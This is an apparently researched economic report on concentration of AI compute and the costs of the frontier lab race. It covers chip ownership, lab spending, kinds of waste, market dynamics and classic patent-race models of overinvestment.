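# Compute concentration and the cost of the frontier AI race: would shared effort achieve more with less?

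## Who holds the compute, and what would count as waste?

The most capable AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, come from a small number of competing companies. Much of the competition is over compute, which means either the processing capacity of AI chips or the amount of calculation done with it. Engineers count calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Critics of the race say that rival companies pay several times over for the same discoveries, and that the money, chips and electricity would do more good elsewhere. Defenders reply that rivalry brings in the money, that separate teams try different ideas, and that customers get lower prices. People disagree partly because they use "waste" to mean different things, and partly because of confusion about who has the chips.

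### What the compute is for

A frontier lab, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available at the time, spends compute on exploration, final training runs and inference. Exploration covers experiments, failed runs, the production of synthetic training data and models that are never released. A final training run produces a model that the company releases. During the run, chips adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until its outputs are good enough. Inference is running the finished model to answer users.

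Sharing would reduce some of these activities much more than others. If a rival shared its results, a lab could skip some of its exploration and perhaps a whole final training run. It could skip almost no inference, because each answer to each user has to be computed separately.

The research group Epoch AI reported in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (experiments plus final training runs). In 2024, research and development took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final runs. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, research and training took most of the 2025 compute bill, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

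### Owners and users

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 (H100e) by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can theoretically perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit is crude because it ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal for some work. For example, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when capacity on the 8-bit measure grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

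A few companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, as the industry calls companies with very large data centers, owned 71% of it in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth. These figures are based on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and they exclude chips smuggled into China. The clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google also control 58% of hyperscale data center capacity, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by Channel Dive.

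The owners are mostly not the labs with the best-known models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and Epoch AI's ownership figures credit a rented chip to the cloud company that supplies it. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs draw on their parents' fleets, which also serve search, advertising and, in Google's case, outside customers. For use, as opposed to ownership, Epoch AI published these estimates for December 2025:

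| Developer | Compute in use, median (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Parent company |

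OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers year by year. Epoch AI derived its estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI from the capacity at the end of 2025, 1.9 gigawatts. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gives nearly the same figure, 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic depends on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that cheaper chips or growth late in the year might explain the difference, and it widens its interval for Anthropic to account for this uncertainty. The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither parent company publishes how it allocates its chips.

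The five labs' medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. If the delay between sale and operation is one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five labs used about 38% of them. If it is two quarters, about 12 million were running and the labs used about half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five probably had less than half. The shorter delay also looks more realistic, because CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. The remaining compute probably went to systems that choose advertisements and posts, to smaller developers, to image, biology and robotics models, and to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download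 and run.

If all five labs divided their compute as OpenAI did, their research and development used about 3 million H100e, or a fifth of the compute then running. That is a rough upper limit on what sharing research could have saved, which is one part of the critics' case. The actual saving would have been smaller, because someone would still have had to do the work once.

The ceiling is rising, though. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of running compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI works through a simple case where the two start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Spending since then fits the general direction. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

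Rival AI companies already rent computing capacity from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that xAI had built for its own models, and part of its successor. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, and Meta rents it from Google. A lab with spare hardware can therefore rent it to a competitor that has too little, without any joint project.

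### The bill for 2026

Hyperscalers' capital expenditure, their spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment, rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which combines reported spending with analysts' forecasts, puts the 2026 figure at $777 billion. The companies' own guidance in late October gave similar totals. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) added up $720–740 billion for four of them: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the total for five companies at up to $828 billion. Epoch AI expected worldwide AI investment to reach an annual rate close to $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

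Capital expenditure overstates how much compute companies gain immediately, because some of it pays for data center leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). The spending is also straining the companies' finances. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after such investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026).

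The labs' own compute bills are much smaller. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives the company's total 2025 spending, based on audited accounts. Compute would be nearly half of that total if the two figures use compatible accounting. Brockman's number may prove too low. *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spending accelerated in the second half of 2026 and that the company now expects to pay out $45 billion more in cash than it takes in, roughly 80% above its forecast. It expects about $35 billion of revenue, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina,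 2026).

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026) and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for the year would be about $29 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together would then spend around $80 billion, roughly a tenth of hyperscaler capital expenditure. The comparison is loose because capital expenditure buys equipment that will run for years, while the labs' bills are mostly rent for a single year. The two sums also can't be added, because when Amazon buys chips and Anthropic rents them, both payments are for the same hardware.

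Both labs have planned far more spending for later years. A July presentation from OpenAI put compute and infrastructure spending for 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion, compared with the target of around $600 billion the company gave in February. Stan (2026) cautions in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the later figure may cover more categories. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to the filing covered in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Those payments are spread over about two decades, so the two totals are close but imply different annual rates of spending.

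### Four ways to waste it

High spending is not necessarily wasteful. Economists judge waste by opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same money, chips, power or people. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The opportunity cost to society is whatever the chip factories, power stations and construction crews would otherwise have produced.

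The price of compute can differ from its opportunity cost. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for compute under short-term commitments, at well above the price of its multi-year contracts. The premium is a transfer from Anthropic to its suppliers, so society loses only if the chips would otherwise have been used for something more valuable. Opportunity cost can also exceed the price, as when a company treats chips it already owns as free although another user would pay a great deal for an hour on them.

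Critics who complain of waste usually mean duplicated research, which is work that a second developer would not need to do if it had the first one's results. Suppose that two labs each use 10,000 chip-days to learn which mixture of data best trains a model to write code, and both arrive at the same mixture. The second lab's work produced no new knowledge. But if the second lab tries other mixtures, or catches a mistake in the first lab's method, some of the apparent repetition is useful. Sharing results also takes work, since researchers must write them up and the recipient must adapt them to different chips and software. The waste is therefore the repeated work that yields nothing new, minus the work that sharing would have required.

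Using a larger model than a task needs also wastes compute. If a small model would sort email as well as a large one, using the large one wastes compute on every email. This has little to do with the number of labs. A single merged developer would waste just as much if it sent every request to its biggest model, and a lab with ten competitors could avoid the waste by sending easy requests to a smaller model.

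Capacity can be bought too early or sit idle. At the end of 2025, somewhere between 4 and 8 million H100e had been sold but were not running. Much of this gap follows from growth. A stock that triples every year grows by about a third each quarter, so a three-month installation time is enough to leave nearly a quarter of all the chips ever sold uninstalled. Buying before the need exists is costlier. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective per year, so a company that buys a year too soon gets roughly a quarter less computing for its money. Whether the industry is doing this now is disputed. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply, but by December The Information was reporting unsold servers and falling rental rates.

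The last kind is spending that only moves market share. Economists use the term business stealing for profit that an innovator takes from its rivals, which benefits the innovator but not society. If a lab spends an extra $1 billion to release a model two months before a competitor releases an equally good one, users benefit from having it sooner. Whatever the lab earns beyond that benefit comes at the competitor's expense, and the $1 billion of chips and power is used up. Labs also cut prices to win customers, but a price cut leaves money with customers instead of using up resources. Price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

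One project can belong to several of these kinds. A hurried training run that reproduces a rival's model to win back customers is both duplication and business stealing, so measuring each kind separately and adding the results would count some dollars twice.

### The missing comparison

All four kinds of waste imply a comparison with some better arrangement. For shared effort, the comparison is with a world in which the labs reached the same capability by pooling their compute, their results or both. No experiment can test this counterfactual directly. A proper trial would need many separate AI industries, with half of them randomly assigned to share. There is only one industry, and its five or so very large labs watch and react to each other. If two of them merged, the others would change their plans, and an observer could not separate the effect of the merger from the effect of the response.

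Investors back OpenAI and Anthropic partly because they hope to own the winner, and nobody knows how much of that money a joint project with no winner to own would have attracted. "The same capability" is also hard to define, since one model may write better code and another may answer medical questions better. The most useful evidence would be the labs' records of failed experiments, which they have the strongest reason to keep secret. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how labs divide their compute or what happened in industries where competitors pooled research.

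### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that the labs should work together may mean that sharing would let the world reach a given capability with less money, fewer chips and less power. They may mean that sharing would let the world reach it sooner. Or they may want cooperation as a way to slow development below the pace that competing firms would set.

A joint project can save resources but slow progress, as a hypothetical example shows. Two labs each spend 100 units on research, and 40 of each lab's units go to problems that the other is solving in the same way. Together they spend 200 units and get 160 units' worth of distinct results. A joint project could get the same results for 160, saving a fifth. If it kept the full budget of 200, it could spend the other 40 on new work and progress faster. But if investors no longer feared backing the loser and provided only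 120, the joint project would discover less than the two rivals did, even without duplicating any work.

The claim about pace differs because it depends on what people want from the technology and what they fear. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases counts each month of delay as a loss, while someone who thinks safety research and public institutions are falling behind may count it as a gain and accept some waste to get it. The second person has a reason to oppose pooling if it works as well as its advocates hope, because a joint project that stopped duplicating work without cutting its budget would reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

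## What does a lab gain by being ahead?

A lab with the best model can charge more than its rivals and take customers from them until one catches up. Part of that reward comes from new value for customers, and part is revenue a competitor would otherwise have earned. The number of labs that can afford to compete for it depends on the cost of developing and running a model.

### Expensive to develop, cheap to run

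A lab pays a large fixed cost to train a general model and a smaller one to adapt it to a field such as medicine, regardless of how many people use it. After that, each answer costs little, according to Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), an economic study of the market for large models. If development costs $6 billion and running the model costs $2 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), a lab that sells a quadrillion tokens must charge $8 per million to break even, while one that sells ten times as many need only charge $2.60.

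Published training costs understate the fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, but note that such estimates usually leave out trial runs. The omission is large, since Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the research and development compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, as they had at OpenAI.

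Epoch AI has also compiled what three developers spent on compute in 2025:

| Developer | Period | Revenue ($ million) | R&D compute ($ million) | Inference compute ($ million) | R&D compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full year | 4,500 | 4,100 | 2,700 | $0.91 |
| MiniMax | January–September | 53 | 142 | 38 | $2.68 |
| Z.ai | January–June | 27 | 183 | 9 | $6.78 |

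Z.ai spent about 20 times as much on research and development compute as on inference, while Anthropic spent only 1.5 times as much. Economies of scale should produce this pattern, but three companies are a small sample, and young firms in most industries spend ahead of their sales. The Anthropic figures are less reliable than the other two companies' because Epoch AI took them from press reports rather than a stock market filing.

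### Is there room for more than one?

Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. Let F be the fixed cost of development, c the cost of serving one unit and Q the number of units that customers want. One firm's total cost is F + cQ, while two firms that split the market together pay 2F + cQ. The difference, F, is the most that a merger of two identical developers could save.

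If the two products are interchangeable, each firm undercuts the other until the price falls to c, and neither recovers F. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the AI industry was close to it in November 2024. Many observers then believed the leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs. When users compared answers to their own requests, OpenAI's best model had only about a 55% chance of beating Google's.

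Korinek and Vipra expected rising development costs to push firms out. For example, if labs together earn $60 billion a year above running costs, and staying at the frontier costs each lab $15 billion a year, the market can support four labs. If that cost triples while earnings only double, the market can support two. Korinek and Vipra left open whether development costs or earnings would grow faster.

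Revenue appears to be growing faster than compute spending at only one of the two biggest independent labs. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025, while its compute bill was less than three times as large. OpenAI expects its 2026 revenue to be about 2.7 times the 2025 figure, and its president's forecast implies that compute spending will triple. Both compute bills include inference, so they are an imperfect measure of fixed cost. Google and Meta can also pay for development from advertising revenue, so they can stay in a market that could not support them on AI revenue alone.

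Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that the fixed cost is small compared with the sales it makes possible. They take a speculative figure of $1 billion for training GPT-5, add about $5 billion for answering users, and compare the total with more than $10 billion of revenue. But the training run was only a fraction of what OpenAI had to spend to stay at the frontier. About half of its $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 went to research and development. Its revenue that year was $13.07 billion, according to the leaked accounts discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. On those numbers, development compute took about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue, excluding researchers' pay, compared with the ten cents implied by Goldstein and Salib's training figure.

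Goldstein and Salib have a stronger argument about imitation. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, and so falls to an eighth in two years. Performance also rises slowly with compute, so a lab with a tenth of the leader's budget can train a model that is only somewhat worse. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024 for just over $5 million. V3 was far better than GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, which had cost more than $100 million.

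Critics object that the $5 million figure leaves out the cost of DeepSeek's research. Goldstein and Salib answer that anyone can now repeat the run for about that price. They are right about followers, but a lab that wants to lead has no earlier run to repeat. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models has roughly tripled each year, so leading has become more expensive even as following has become cheaper. Reproducing last year's model therefore wastes little money, and the expensive duplication happens among labs that work on the same unsolved problems at the same time.

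Digital markets such as social media often end up with one dominant firm because each new user makes the service better for the others. According to both papers, this effect is weak in AI. Labs now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. A lab needs good problems for this more than it needs many users.

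Korinek and Vipra worry more about a feedback loop in research, where the lab with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster. That concern has grown since 2024. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve its own successors, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Rijo reported that, in an early November amendment to the filing, Anthropic warned it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. A week later, Anthropic said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models. If the loop is strong, a lab could turn a short lead into a longer one, and the record of quick imitation would be a poor guide to the future.

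So far, though, leaders have not kept their position. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra's first draft described a market in which OpenAI was well ahead. Fourteen months later, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Revenue has shifted too. Anthropic had about a third of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, but by the end of September 2026 it had taken in nearly as much as OpenAI expected for the whole year. The comparison is approximate, since the two companies may count sales through cloud partners differently, but it suggests that the market has not tipped toward one firm. The cost structure favors a small number of labs, but there is no evidence yet that it favors only one.

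### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that from January 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025. It averaged about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Closed labs can catch up with each other even faster. OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after a competitor took first place on a popular leaderboard, as it did when Google overtook it in August 2024.

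A lead in sales can outlast a lead on benchmarks. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines purchases on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%, according to a passage of the paper quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Many buyers were therefore paying about ten times as much for something that the benchmarks did not measure. That could be reliability, security, legal terms, habit or taste. Goldstein and Salib note, for example, that some people find Claude's manner less frustrating than ChatGPT's.

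Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of how falling behind affects a lab's revenue. Mowshowitz thinks the company struggled because its models had become weaker relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of its Opus model, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Revenue growth dropped from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, though the increase in dollars shrank less sharply, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. A summer lull could also explain the slowdown, as could the difficulty of more than doubling revenue every three months. But if Mowshowitz is right, several months of weaker products slowed Anthropic's growth, but revenue still rose.

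Large customers may be slow to leave. According to Sacra, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and they supplied 74% of its revenue. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which on the usual definition means that customers from a year earlier were now spending nine times as much. Rapid adoption explains much of that increase, so we can't tell from it how many customers would stay if a rival had a clearly better model.

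### What buyers do when prices fall

The price of a given level of capability falls sharply once several labs can supply it. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, reports that the price of GPT-4-class models fell by around 90% in 16 months. In a later version of their study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis find that the price of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold.

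Buyers have mostly used these savings to buy better models. The average price per token, weighted by use, stayed fairly flat even as each level of capability got cheaper, according to a talk abstract in Bay Area Science's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. On Demirer and colleagues' numerical scale of model intelligence, the median score, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year. asator quotes these figures from the published article in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. A lab that keeps selling last year's model therefore loses revenue both because the price falls and because customers switch to better models.

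In the Toulouse economists' model, a closed lab facing a cheap open-weight rival should cut prices most for customers with moderately demanding work, who might otherwise leave or split their work between suppliers. Customers with simple needs switch to the rival, and those with the most demanding work stay with the lab's premium product.

Some buyers split their work between models. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once, and that a new model gains users quickly before its use stabilizes within weeks. The study of Azure and OpenRouter found that more firms had begun to use several models but most still concentrated their use on one, a pattern that Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. Both findings can be true, since one concerns apps and the other firms. The choice of marketplace matters too, because OpenRouter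 is designed for moving between models and probably attracts people who want to do so. *State of AI* (2026), which analyzes 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, nevertheless treats that traffic as a representative cross-section of use.

Demirer and colleagues' preliminary estimates put the short-run price elasticity of demand just above one, so a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1%. Suppose a lab sells 100 units at $1 each and spends 40 cents on compute for each. If it cuts the price to 90 cents and the elasticity is 1.1, sales rise to about 112 units. Revenue barely changes, at $101, but the compute bill rises from $40 to $45 and profit falls from $60 to $56. A lab has little to gain from such a cut unless it expects a larger response later, as customers build products around the cheaper model. In the short run, it does better to release a model that people will pay more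 for, which requires research.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's filing is the most detailed public record of what a frontier lab earns. The first-quarter figures below come from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | –$1.7 billion |
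| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | –$0.6 billion |

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned only about 70 cents per dollar of compute in the last quarter of 2025. The compute bill also covers research and training, so this ratio is not the profit margin on answering users' queries. But its rise in the first half of 2026 shows that sales grew fast enough to pay for more of the fixed cost.

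Anthropic's third-quarter loss came mainly from short-term compute bought at high prices and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Of its $104.0 billion net loss for the nine months, $94.3 billion came from revaluing notes that convert into shares and similar instruments, because the shares it would owe the holders rose in value as the company did. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year.

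OpenAI's 2025 accounts are much weaker, with an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It spent about $2.60 for every dollar it took in. OpenAI was not close to making a profit, even though it had the industry's best-known product and nearly three times Anthropic's revenue that year.

### A prize that must be won again

A short lead is worth less than a long one, but labs have to keep winning it, so their total spending can still be high. If the best model earns $1 billion a month more than it would in second place, a secure five-year lead is worth $60 billion, and once a lab had it, the others would have little reason to try again for several years. If leads last only four months, each is worth $4 billion and there are 15 contests in five years. Four labs that each spend $900 million per contest would together spend $54 billion to win leads worth $60 billion.

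Shorter leads do not always raise spending. Labs would also compete harder for a lead that lasted five years, and if leads lasted only a week, nobody could recover the cost of development. Goldstein and Salib draw on the work of the Nobel laureates Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt to argue that innovation peaks between these extremes, where firms face enough competition to push them to innovate and keep enough profit to reward them for it. They suggest that AI, with about four firms at the frontier and many quick imitators, may be near that point. They also say that the innovations "certainly" outweigh the cost of duplicated investment, but they estimate neither. Their better argument is that nobody can forecast which approach will work, so several companies have to make large bets.

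Speed matters more because buyers settle on a model quickly. If use of a new model stabilizes within weeks, a lab that releases an equal product four months late must persuade people who have already chosen. Staying close to the front also preserves a lab's chance of winning the next round, so it is worth the money even in a year when the lab expects to come second.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting. He reasoned that Google could use any surplus equipment elsewhere in its business. Anthropic has no search engine or advertising system that could use spare chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview revisited by Fortune (2026) that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center".

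Customers then wanted more compute than Anthropic's long-term contracts could supply, so it had to buy short-term compute at a premium. In June, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold, which is a strong reason to order early. But seven of Anthropic's contracts add up to $630 billion, and Tully reports that 70% of the total is non-cancellable. Anthropic would therefore owe about $441 billion even if demand slowed or a rival took its customers and it no longer needed the capacity.

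### Customers' gains and competitors' losses

Revenue is a poor measure of what society gets from a better model. For example, a company might value a year's use of model A at $120 and pay $100 for it. A rival then releases model B, which is worth $130 to the company and also sells for $100. Each model costs its maker $40 to run. The company switches and is $10 better off, while B's maker gains $60 of profit and A's maker loses $60. If developing B cost $50 per customer, its maker has a net gain of $10, but society is $40 worse off.

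The result changes if the customer had never used AI before. Model B then creates $90 of value, which is its worth to the customer minus the cost of running it. The customer keeps $30 and the lab gets $60, so the $50 of development was well spent. Fradkin found that some real releases mainly attracted new users while others mainly took demand from competing models, so the total amount of business stealing depends on the mix.

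New demand clearly accounts for a large part of the growth. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 exceeded its 2025 total by almost $29 billion, and OpenAI still expected its revenue to rise by about $22 billion over the year. Customers had to spend more in total for both to grow that much. But OpenAI might have grown faster without Anthropic, and the sales it missed would count as business stealing even though its revenue never fell.

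Customers can spend more on AI without benefiting as much as they hoped. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI and concluded that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Some of these buyers may be paying to learn what the technology can do, which could still be worthwhile.

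If competition stays fierce, customers should get most of the gains. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only 1% as profit, because rivals force prices down to the cost of running the models. Each would earn $100 billion in a world economy of $672 trillion. They present this as one of many possibilities and add that a company with market power elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains instead.

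Suppliers already take a large share of what the labs spend. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Further up the supply chain, Nvidia had 98% of the market for data center graphics chips in early 2024, by one estimate.

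## Why might rivals spend more than society would choose?

A lab sets its research budget according to its own expected profit, including profit it would take from rivals. This business stealing tends to make it spend too much. But the lab also ignores benefits to its customers and to other researchers who build on its work, which makes it spend too little. Economists have studied which effect is larger for decades, mostly in the context of patents and industrial research. Their answers depend on a few assumptions, some of which fit AI better than others.

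### Competing for a fixed prize

In the simplest model, N firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If one firm spends s and all the firms together spend S, that firm's expected profit is

V × s/S − s

An extra dollar raises the firm's chance of winning by (S − s)/S², so the firm keeps adding money until V(S − s)/S² = 1. Identical firms spend the same amount, which means that S = Ns. Each firm therefore spends V(N − 1)/N², and

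total spending = V(N − 1)/N

With five labs and a prize of $100 billion, each lab spends $16 billion, for a total of $80 billion. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, worth $20 billion, so it expects a $4 billion profit. If each lab cut its budget to $1.6 billion, their chances would stay the same and they would save $72 billion in total. But a lab that made the cut alone would have only about a 2% chance of winning.

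All $80 billion is waste in this model, because the prize exists whether or not anyone spends anything. Real research also produces knowledge and the product that the labs want to sell. Suppose developing that product would have taken $30 billion of the spending under any arrangement, and another $20 billion pays for useful findings that only one lab makes. The waste is then the remaining $30 billion. So $80 billion is an upper bound, and it holds only if the labs estimate the prize correctly. If they expect $200 billion and the prize turns out to be $100 billion, they will have spent $160 billion.

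*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the AI boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue. Firms in the model invest more than the benefits to society justify, which makes the boom prone to a disruptive end. The paper compares the current boom with the canal and railway manias of the nineteenth century.

Total spending also depends on how much an extra dollar improves a lab's odds. If doubling a lab's budget raises its odds against each rival by only 41%, instead of doubling them, the same derivation gives a total of $40 billion, half as much.

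### Racing to be first

The contest leaves out time, although an earlier discovery is usually worth more. In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Loury (1979) modeled a race in which each firm pays x at the start and gets an arrival rate h(x), which is its chance per unit of time of making the discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. If N firms each have a rate of h per year, the average wait for the first discovery is 1/(Nh) years.

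Let P be the value of the discovery to the winner, r the interest rate and a the combined arrival rate of a firm's rivals. The firm's expected profit is

P × h(x)/(r + a + h(x)) − x

The r in the denominator reduces the prize for the wait, and the a reduces it for the risk that a rival gets there first. The firm spends until its last dollar brings back exactly a dollar. With identical firms, a = (N − 1)h, and the condition is

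P × h′ × (r + (N − 1)h)/(r + Nh)² = 1

where h′ is the extra arrival rate that one more dollar buys.

Now suppose that a planner runs the same N teams for the benefit of society, which values the discovery at W. The planner doesn't care which team succeeds. The expected net benefit is W × Nh/(r + Nh) − Nx, and the planner's condition is

W × h′ × r/(r + Nh)² = 1

At equal spending, the two conditions differ only in that the firm has P(r + (N − 1)h) where the planner has W × r. Both gain from an earlier discovery, but the firm also gains from beating its rivals, which is where the (N − 1)h comes from. The rivals overspend only if

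W/P < 1 + (N − 1)h/r

For example, suppose five labs race for a discovery worth $100 billion to the winner, the interest rate is 10% a year, and a lab's arrival rate grows with the square root of its spending. If each lab ends up with an arrival rate of 0.2 a year, the condition for the firm implies that each spends about $7.4 billion. Together they spend $37 billion, and the first discovery takes a year on average. If the discovery is also worth $100 billion to society, a planner with the same five teams would spend $7.5 billion in total and wait 2.2 years on average.

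But the threshold in this example is 1 + 4 × 0.2/0.1 = 9. If the discovery is worth $900 billion to society, the rivals' $37 billion is the right amount, and if it is worth more, they spend too little. Loury treated private and social value as equal. On that assumption, each firm spends too much, and too many firms enter the race.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption: firms keep paying until somebody makes the discovery, instead of paying everything at the start. A firm's expected profit, leaving out any fixed cost, becomes (Ph − x)/(r + a + h), where x is now spending per year. The firm's condition is h′[P(r + (N − 1)h) + x] = r + Nh and the planner's is h′[Wr + Nx] = r + Nh. The rivals therefore overspend only if

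W/P < 1 + (N − 1)(h − x/P)/r

This threshold is lower because a discovery by one lab lets all the others stop paying, and the discovering lab ignores that saving. With the same prize, interest rate, arrival rates and square-root returns as before, each lab pays $9 billion a year and the threshold falls from 9 to 5.4.

The two models also differ on how a firm responds to new competitors. When more firms enter, each firm spends less in Loury's model but spends at a faster rate in Lee and Wilde's. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, warns that this difference is smaller than it looks, because a firm that spends faster may still spend less in total if the race ends sooner. In both models, the discovery comes sooner when there are more rivals. A third model, by Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), compares a market that any firm can enter with a planner who chooses the number of teams.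 According to Vickers, it gives no general answer about which would have more teams.

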